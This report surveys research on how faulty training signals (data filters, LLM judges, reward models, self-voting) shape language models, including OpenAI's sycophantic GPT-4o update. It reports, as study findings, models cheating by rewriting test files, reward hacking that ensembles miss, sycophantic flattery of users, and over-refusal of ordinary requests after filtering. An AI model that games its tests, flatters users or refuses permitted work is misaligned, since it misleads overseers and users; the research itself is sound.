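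Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters for a broader comparison, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). Quality filtering improved results on most tests even though it left less text to train on. Toxicity filtering made the models produce less toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognising toxicity. According to the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), Leo Gao found in 2021 that aggressive quality filtering made GPT-like models worse at a wide range of tasks, because the filter's score was a poor stand-in for quality.

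Nait Saada and colleagues studied why quality filters help. They trained 350-million-parameter models on web text selected using several trusted collections, at several levels of strictness. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. For most collections, though, stricter filtering at first improved the models' predictions of the trusted text itself and then, unexpectedly, made them worse. With two of the collections, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the trusted text less well than a model trained on unfiltered web pages.

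This happens because the formula gives a low score to text that closely resembles ordinary web pages. Some trusted text does, and a strict filter removes web pages like it. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided a trusted collection into tenths by score, stricter filtering steadily improved the model's predictions of the top tenth and sharply worsened its predictions of the bottom tenth. The top tenth was also the most similar to the benchmark questions. A strict filter can therefore raise benchmark scores while making the model worse at predicting some of the text that its developers chose as an example of quality.

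That may be a good tradeoff for a developer who mainly wants better benchmark results. In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues kept the best-scoring 20% of web pages as a trusted collection large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that collection reached 50.1% accuracy. When they instead used the collection to train a new classifier, and trained a model on the top 1% of pages it selected, accuracy was 53.8%. They conclude that these filters work mainly by removing bad text, and advise against using them to select a very small, high-quality corpus.

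The researchers also tested whether the score measures general quality. If it did, training on high-scoring text might help a model predict low-scoring text too. When they deliberately shuffled the words in documents, they saw a similar effect, as models trained on less shuffled text often predicted heavily shuffled collections better than models trained on those collections did. They found no such pattern with classifier scores. The scores seem to reflect similarity in style or subject more than quality.

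### Filters that remove dangerous knowledge

Some developers filter pretraining text to keep a model from learning dangerous subjects. In this report, a dangerous page that gets through the filter is a false positive, and a harmless page that the filter removes is a false negative. Papers on the subject usually use the terms the other way round.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data to try to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers, producing a list of 6,178 terms. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents. In a test set where just over a third of the documents were on the target subject, the list caught 98% of those documents, but only 44% of the documents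 it flagged were on the subject. The list included terms as general as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells".

In a less strict version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and could restore them. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with different combinations of the two filters, in pretraining and in a shorter final stage on more specialised text. The table shows the models' accuracy.

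| Filter in pretraining | Filter in the final stage | Target subject, multiple choice | Target subject, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Guessing gives about 25% on questions about the target subject. All the filters removed much of the unwanted knowledge, and losing many harmless documents made little difference to the average score on general tests. But those tests mostly cover common sense, reading and school subjects, while the wrongly removed documents were probably concentrated in biology and medicine. Losing harmless knowledge about vaccines, for example, would hardly change the average. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing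 so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

### Why random errors do not wash out of such a filter

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deliberately varied a filter's errors. They removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and their filter could remove single tokens instead of whole documents. With their best classifier, a 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with 1/30 of the compute.

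They then flipped some of the classifier's verdicts at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. The classifier was already wrong about 11% of tokens, as measured against labels that were themselves imperfect. If a is its accuracy and r the share of verdicts flipped, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a),

so flipping 10% of verdicts raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Even small increases from the starting level made the filter much less effective. At high error rates, further errors made less difference.

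Random errors mostly average out in reinforcement learning because correct verdicts counteract the wrong ones. But when a filter misses a medical passage, the model learns some medicine from it, and catching other passages doesn't reverse that. Removing harmless pages by chance does less harm, because similar pages usually remain and teach the model much the same things.

Developers can use this asymmetry by setting the threshold so that the filter catches nearly everything dangerous, along with much that is harmless. Rathi and Radford removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens in different runs. Aggressive filtering worsened performance on other subjects too, but larger models came closer to losing only the medical knowledge. The approach depends on having enough harmless text left, so it offers little protection to a small category that the classifier consistently mislabels as the target,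 because no similar pages remain.

### Marking text instead of removing it

Labelling avoids the loss of text that filtering causes. Korbak and colleagues tested the good and bad markers described in the opening section on models of roughly 100 million parameters. They used a separate automatic scorer for each of three kinds of unwanted text: toxic language, personal information and badly formatted code. Compared with ordinary pretraining, the markers reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten, even with prompts designed to provoke it, without lowering performance on other tasks. Marking the text from the start also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback.

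Markers did not give the best results in every comparison. *Aligning language models with human preferences* reports that filtering did better than markers on HumanEval, a programming test, and that a method that directly makes unwanted text less likely was better at withstanding attempts to provoke toxic output. The thesis also reports that later work got good results on toxicity by marking only a fraction of the pretraining text.

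In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to models with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers rated the safety of web text from 0, the safest, to 5. The researchers kept the worse of the two ratings for each text, which catches more unsafe text but also flags more safe text by mistake. They then inserted copies of a warning marker at random positions in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of its length. When the trained model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the warning marker, and picks the most probable of the rest.

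Maini and colleagues also used language models to turn unsafe text into three kinds of training material: versions that explain the dangers, conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and moral lessons. Every model they tested went through safety training and then ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

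| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with the safest rating | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| The full method, including markers | 8.4% |

In the second row, removing all the unsafe text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful text cannot learn how to respond to it. The safest text may also have been less varied, and the five-point difference could be partly due to chance.

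O'Brien and colleagues tested two of these models again, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better and was easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of compliance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small number of documents, but not against tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't require special facts.

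### What a wrong label teaches

The classifier's errors remain when a developer labels pages instead of filtering them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pages are bad and the classifier misclassifies 10% of both the good and the bad pages. A filter keeps 855 good pages and 5 bad ones, so about 0.6% of the filtered corpus is bad. If the developer labels the pages instead, the good marker appears on the same 860 pages. A model that learned perfectly what follows the good marker would therefore, when prompted with it, write bad text as often as a model trained on the filtered corpus.

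The difference lies in the other 140 pages, of which 95 are good and 45 bad. A model trained on filtered text never sees them, while a model trained on labelled text learns from all of them:

| The classifier's error | Effect in a filter | Effect in a label |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts a bad page | The model learns the content | The model learns the content and associates it with the good marker |
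| It rejects a good page | The model does not learn the content | The model learns the content but associates it with the bad marker |

Wrong labels could also distort Maini and colleagues' search procedure. It always discards half the possible continuations, even when all of them are harmless, so it would tend to discard wording that the classifier had wrongly flagged. To check for a related problem, they tested 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful and found that their method did not make the model refuse more of them.

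An advantage of labels is that mistakes stay in the data, where a developer can find and correct them before the next training run. But labelling is a weak safeguard for dangerous knowledge, because the model still learns the facts that the developer wanted to keep from it. Anyone who can remove the marker or fine-tune the model may be able to recover them.

Neither Korbak and colleagues nor Maini and colleagues trained models on labels with deliberately varied error rates, so it is unknown how quickly a marker's benefit fades as its labels get worse.

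### A comparison under the same errors

The closest experiment instead used labels to control which part of the network learns from each text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of a network for unwanted knowledge. Text labelled as unwanted could change only that part. On some text labelled as wanted, the researchers switched the reserved part off so the rest of the network learned to work without it. Unlabelled text could change the whole network. After training, they set the reserved part to zero, which was meant to delete the unwanted knowledge.

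They tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge and a model of 64 million parameters. To imitate a classifier that misses some Spanish text, they moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled text. A filter would leave these same stories in the corpus. The filtered model's Spanish improved quickly once even a few stories got through. The model with the reserved part ended up worse at Spanish than the filtered model at every nonzero error rate they tested.

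The method tolerates missed Spanish stories because the reserved part of the network has already learned Spanish from the labelled ones. The unlabelled stories therefore mostly change that part too, and the researchers delete what it has learned. However, the resulting model predicted English less well than a model trained on filtered data. Shilov and colleagues varied only the share of Spanish stories left unlabelled, and did not test the effect of wrongly labelling English stories as Spanish.

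A more realistic test used an ordinary topic classifier to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. At the same performance on other subjects, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did, whether the filter took out only biology articles or also those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Training needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance. The largest model tested had 254 million parameters, and the results do not show how a model would respond if its good and bad markers were wrong.

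### Whether later training repairs the damage

Fine-tuning can hide differences that pretraining has left between models. Right after safety training, all of Maini and colleagues' models refused nearly every harmful request, whether or not they had received the special pretraining. The models with standard pretraining became much less safe only after the additional fine-tuning on mathematics. A developer who tested the models only right after safety training would have concluded that the pretraining text made no difference.

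Markers added late were also less durable. When the researchers used the warning marker only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training, compared with about 8% when they used it in pretraining. The model with late markers had standard pretraining, so some of this difference may come from the rewritten text and refusals that the other model had seen.

Knowledge that a filter has removed is harder to restore than safe behaviour is to disrupt. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens about the removed subject, and the models relearned it much less readily than models protected by other methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of it. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the filtered models needed 85–92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an unfiltered model. This is useful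 when a filter has removed dangerous knowledge, but it also implies that general fine-tuning will not restore useful knowledge removed by mistake.

A developer who knows what is missing can add it back. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering arises early in training, so the original developer could add the removed text back later fairly efficiently. But the developer may never learn that anything is missing, and search tools can hide the gap. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about the removed subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a test that allowed searching could miss the gap.

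Filtering also affects how well a model learns to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained on text with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily tell a subject it has never learned from those it has. Removing toxic text, however, makes toxicity harder for a model to recognise, perhaps because toxic text mostly uses words that also occur in harmless text.

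The evidence on dialect is less complete. Xu and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues showed that toxicity filters make models worse at predicting dialect text, but they did not test whether later fine-tuning on dialect would repair the loss. None of the studies described here tested whether quality filters that copy a language model's ratings also make models worse at handling dialect.

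## Panels of judges, related judges and repeated rounds of training

An obvious remedy for one judge's errors is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. How well this works depends on whether the judges err on the same answers. Suppose five judges each get 20% of their verdicts wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three judges err at once, which has a probability of

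10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058,

or about 6%. If the five always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time and the extra judges add only cost.

Real panels fall in between. Suppose each of the five judges is wrong on 20% of answers. They share a blind spot covering 10% of answers, where all of them are wrong, and their errors elsewhere are independent. The majority is then wrong on about 11% of answers, and about nine in ten of its errors come from the blind spot. Voting removes most of the independent errors, which reinforcement learning tends to average out anyway, but keeps the systematic ones.

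### How many independent votes a panel contains

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap for nine language models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their majority label counted as correct. The judges were wrong on 28–36% of items. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The average, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

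effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

If further judges were equally correlated, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1/φ, or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. In a simulation, a panel of independent judges with the same error rates was right on about 94% of items in the main task. When all nine actual judges agreed on an item, they were wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the actual and simulated panels, even with access to the correct answers.

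Some of the shared errors may not be real mistakes, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and the nine models may sometimes have sided with a large minority of the annotators. But a test on pairs of chatbot answers also gave about two effective votes.

Using more varied judges helps only somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Changing the model family, prompt style or seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

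The overlap may also grow as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the team measured how far agreement exceeded what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

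Models of similar ability from different developers made mistakes that were more alike at higher levels of ability. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend, and the team could not establish its cause. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Panels as training judges

The first training experiments with panels used reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used a larger "gold" reward model as the true reward, as Gao and colleagues had. It compared three ways of combining several small reward models: taking the average score, taking the lowest score, and lowering the average when the members disagree. An ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, choosing the best of many answers by average score still led to a decline in the true reward, but the other two methods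 prevented it. In reinforcement learning, those two methods prevented the decline completely only when combined with a small KL penalty.

Methods that rely on disagreement within an ensemble cannot catch an error that every member makes. If three reward models give a bad answer 9, 3 and 8 points, the lowest score exposes it, but if all three give it 9, their scores don't reveal the error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not stop because all their members had similar error patterns. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs worked better than those whose members differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. This fits the later finding by Christian and colleagues that reward models inherit preferences from the language models they are built on.

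In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of LLM judges in rubric training. They trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with GRPO and measured its score on HealthBench. In some runs, if the two judges' ratings of an answer differed by more than 30% of the scale, the answer received its group's average score, so that training neither reinforced nor discouraged it. In others, the researchers also gave more weight to the judge that was more certain of its rating, as shown by the probabilities it assigned to each possible rating.

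| Training judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 |
| The same, ignoring disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by certainty | 0.330 |
| The same, ignoring disagreements | 0.364 |

Plain averaging gave a result between those of the two judges. The best combination beat every individual judge in all seven HealthBench themes. But ignoring disagreements without weighting by certainty gave 0.295 for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, well below either judge alone. On difficult science questions, the best pair scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant over five runs.

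The medical gain is also less certain than it appears in the table. The team chose the 30% limit by comparing scores on a subset of HealthBench. On that subset, limits of 25% and 35% both did worse than no limit, which suggests that results vary a good deal between runs. The published margins of error for HealthBench account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the grader for the test, but the best pair still came first when a model from another family regraded the answers.

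The judges' shared bias toward long answers remained a problem. Training with any one of four judges made answers two to three times as long. When two judges both favor long answers, ignoring their disagreements cannot remove that bias, just as Yue and Vance's jury could not remove a blind spot that its members shared. A direct penalty for length worked better in a run with GPT-4o-mini alone, cutting the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters without lowering the score. Liu, Harrington and colleagues also warn that their filter may discard cases in which one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the other misses.

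### Judges that favour their own answers

Judges can also share tastes with the model whose answers they score. The simplest case is a model that judges its own answers. A high score may then be bias, or the answer may really be better. To separate the two, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 general requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the team kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders. Its self-preference was

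(how often it chose its own answer in both orders) − (how often it chose a given answer by another model in both orders).

The second term removes general habits such as favouring whichever answer comes first. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, against 42%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Models that were good at telling strong answers from weak ones could still be biased. Asking the biased judges to compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

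These results depend on the two scoring models. If both undervalue something that a judge rightly rewards in its own answers, the judge will look biased. The two models' scores correlated at only 0.66. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) instead compared each judge's ranking of its own answer to medical questions with other judges' rankings of the same answer. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did. Revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names offers little protection.

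Judges also favor other models that make mistakes similar to their own. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions without giving the judges an answer key. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). For all nine judges, models more similar to the judge still tended to get higher scores after the team controlled for accuracy.

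### When the judge and the training data share an origin

A model can also acquire a judge's preferences by training on text written by that judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against each other.

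The leakage score measures how much a judge favours its own student. If GPT-4o awards its student 60% of comparisons and Gemini awards that same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score averages this excess over the two judges. The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero does not prove that two judges are fair, because two judges with the same bias would also score near zero.

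The team then varied the connection between judge and student, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Connection between the judge and the student's training | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose the better of two answers | 5.2% |
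| The judge's answers served only as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

The judges recognised their students' answers no better than by guessing. But a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer with 82% accuracy, so each student had learned recognisable patterns. When another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had a similar effect.

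Most of this evidence concerns scores. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained no models on the judges' verdicts, and neither did Goel and colleagues in their test of judges. In *Preference Leakage*, training did change the students, but in most rows of the table this was because they imitated a model's writing. The student was trained on a judge's verdicts only in the fifth row, and the judge later slightly favoured that student. This is weak evidence that training on verdicts passes on a judge's preferences. It does not show that the student became worse, or that an unrelated judge would have trained a better one.

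### Training on the model's own majority vote

The closest possible relationship is a model that supplies its own rewards. In one common method, the model's most frequent answer to a question becomes the key, as in Yue and Vance's experiments, but the model votes again after each update. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, showed that fully optimising for one such vote, with a KL penalty of weight β, changes the odds of the winning answer as follows:

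new odds = old odds × e^(1/β).

In real training, the model moves only part of the way toward the winning answer before the next vote. Suppose that each round doubles the odds of the answer that won the vote. A wrong answer that starts with 40% of the votes has 57% after one round, 73% after two and 91% after four. A right answer that starts with 35% falls to 5% over the same four rounds. Because the model is trained to repeat its own mistake, the mistake becomes more common in the next vote. If the first vote is right, the same process makes the model more reliable.

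He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems in this way. At first it did at least as well on competition problems as a model trained with correct answers. Later the votes became more unanimous while accuracy fell. Most settings affected only when the decline began, and even the most stable ones failed after about 1,000 steps. The team also tried rewarding the model's confidence in its answers instead of agreement between them. In 22 of 25 runs on a single problem, this strengthened whatever answer the model already preferred, right or wrong.

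The starting model mattered too. A Qwen model already fine-tuned on reasoning kept giving mostly correct rewards throughout, while a similar model without that fine-tuning was giving almost only wrong rewards by step 200.

Surprisingly, runs with 128 problems or fewer remained stable over 600 steps, while those with 512 or more collapsed. Scores on other problems rose even when the model trained on 32 problems for which nearly all the first votes were wrong. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorised answers to these few problems without changing its general behaviour.

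*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers a more specific explanation. A change that affects only one problem is rewarded only there, whereas a general habit, such as a preferred number or format, is rewarded on every problem where it brings the answers into agreement. Training on more problems therefore strengthens the push towards shared habits. The collapse disappeared when the researchers removed this shared component from the model's updates and returned when they put it back. This fits Yue and Vance's finding that patterns spread further than single answers. The own-vote runs in that study may have avoided collapse because the answer key stayed fixed.

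A model can supply better rewards when checking an answer is easier than finding it. He et al. tested this on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution and then, following a separate prompt, checked whether the arithmetic worked. The accuracy of these checks fell around step 200 as the model began to exploit them, but accuracy then recovered to above 50%, and the true reward kept rising. With a model already trained to follow instructions, accuracy rose from above 60% to over 80%. The model without this training succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts.

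### Cheating inherited through distillation

Errors can also pass between models through distillation, in which one model learns by imitating another's answers. *Countdown-Code* used the same kind of number puzzle, written as a small program with a test file that the model could edit. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 solutions. The researchers followed common practice and kept only the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating, for example by rewriting the test so that it always succeeded.

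After fine-tuning on these solutions, the models still almost never cheated, so a developer who checked them at that stage would have seen almost nothing wrong. Reinforcement learning then rewarded any solution that passed the test, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of problems. Without the fine-tuning, the same model did not learn to cheat. The faulty test had first let a few cheats into the training data and then led to the model being rewarded for repeating them.

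The cheating examples caused the change. When the researchers removed them before fine-tuning and repeated the rest of the training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved more puzzles than under any of the other countermeasures they tried. The model also copied the examples' method of cheating, nearly always rewriting the test. A smaller model that had discovered cheating during reinforcement learning changed the target number instead.

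Other models reacted differently to the same data. Llama-3.1-8B kept its cheating rate near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. To test whether the smaller models had been trained on too few cheats, the researchers varied the share of cheats in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Even a 5% share was enough to start the cheating in most of them, and higher shares made it start sooner.

Models can avoid inheriting cheating even if the examples of it remain in the training data. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained models on the same task with demonstrations, 10% of which were cheats. The models received one reward based on the test result and another from a second network that learned to tell their answers from the demonstrations. They improved almost as much as with the true reward and rarely cheated. Most demonstrations were honest, so the answers of a model that cheated constantly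 would probably have been easy to tell apart from them.

### When students outperform flawed teachers

A student model can avoid some of its teacher's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones. A GPT-4-level model fine-tuned only on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two. The usual explanation is that the strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge, and the labels mainly indicate which task to do. Burns and colleagues identified imitation of the teacher's errors as a main obstacle.

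Goel and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of smaller models on 15 language tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% after they learned from teachers that averaged 79.2%. Training on correct labels raised it to 86.3%. On questions that the teacher got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, students trained by the teacher still answered 72% correctly, so they had not copied most of these errors.

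Students gained more when they and their teachers initially made different mistakes. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the student's gain weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 after the team controlled for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. The team could not test whether similarity itself affected the gains, because they had no way to make two models more alike without also changing their abilities.

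Theoretical work suggests the same. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, found that the student's expected advantage over its teacher depends on how much the two still disagree after training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes an earlier theory in which the student does better because it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), other explanations rely on training that discourages a close fit to the labels or stops before the student has learned the errors. In all of these accounts, the student is more likely to outperform its teacher when the teacher's errors are scattered. A consistent error, such as rejecting every answer in dialect, is easy to fit, so the student is likely to learn it.

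Weak-to-strong experiments also use a fixed set of labels, whereas in reinforcement learning the student produces the answers that the judge scores, so a stronger student may be better at finding the judge's exploitable errors. And if the mistakes of capable models keep becoming more similar, a student will have fewer chances to correct its teacher.

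## What developers have reported about faulty training signals

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments on models much smaller than commercial ones. Occasionally a company notices odd behaviour in its own models, traces it to a reward and publishes an account. These accounts can cover commercial models trained on many rewards at once, but the company rarely has an otherwise identical training run without the fault for comparison. Not every case involves an automated judge's error, because the faulty reward may have come from people or may have accurately measured the wrong thing.

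### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behaviour to the combined effect of several changes.

OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how memory was used and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the thumbs data had probably contributed, because users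 sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Changes that seem safe separately can do harm together, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If feedback makes up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to user feedback would therefore pass separate tests but reverse the ranking together. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights or explain how it converted the thumbs data into a reward.

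Several checks failed to stop the update:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | None existed |

The user trial was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the measurement that had caused it. A model trained to earn approval would tend to do well in such a trial. The expert testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

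The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavioural problems could now block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned a trial phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

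This was mainly a failure of human feedback and of the choice of target. The thumbs data may have accurately recorded what users liked at the time, but that was a poor measure of what was good for them. Crowdworkers had a similar effect in Bai and colleagues' earlier work when they rewarded evasive answers. An automated judge may have made things worse, since reward models can also give higher scores to answers that agree with the user, but OpenAI does not describe such an error in its accounts.

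Restoring the old version is good evidence that something in the update caused the behaviour, but it does not show which change was responsible, because OpenAI withdrew them all at once. To identify it, the company would have had to train versions with each change left out, and it reported no such comparison. OpenAI was cautious about the cause, saying, for example, that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

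### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward for a playful style led its models, starting with GPT-5.1, to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors more and more often.

In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The team did not find this especially alarming. A single use of "goblin" in an answer is harmless, and the habit had not shown up as a drop in test scores or a sudden jump in a training measure.

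The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

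To find out whether training was also responsible, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, one reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, tended to score the answers that mentioned the creatures higher.

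Comparing answers to the same task is a sensible way to look for such a bias, because methods like GRPO learn only from differences in reward between those answers. But the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the words, since answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored that. Scoring the same answers with and without the creatures would have separated the two effects. OpenAI also did not say how large the difference in scores was.

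### From one personality to the rest

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet the habit of mentioning goblins also appeared without them. When the team tracked both conditions during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. Such a rise can still leave most of the mentions in Nerdy answers. For example, if goblins went from 1% to 4% of Nerdy answers and from 0.05% to 0.2% of others, both rates would quadruple, but Nerdy answers would still mention goblins 20 times as often.

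This fits Yue and Vance's finding that preferences about the form of an answer spread easily to new questions. OpenAI's case suggests that this also happens in large commercial models trained on many other rewards.

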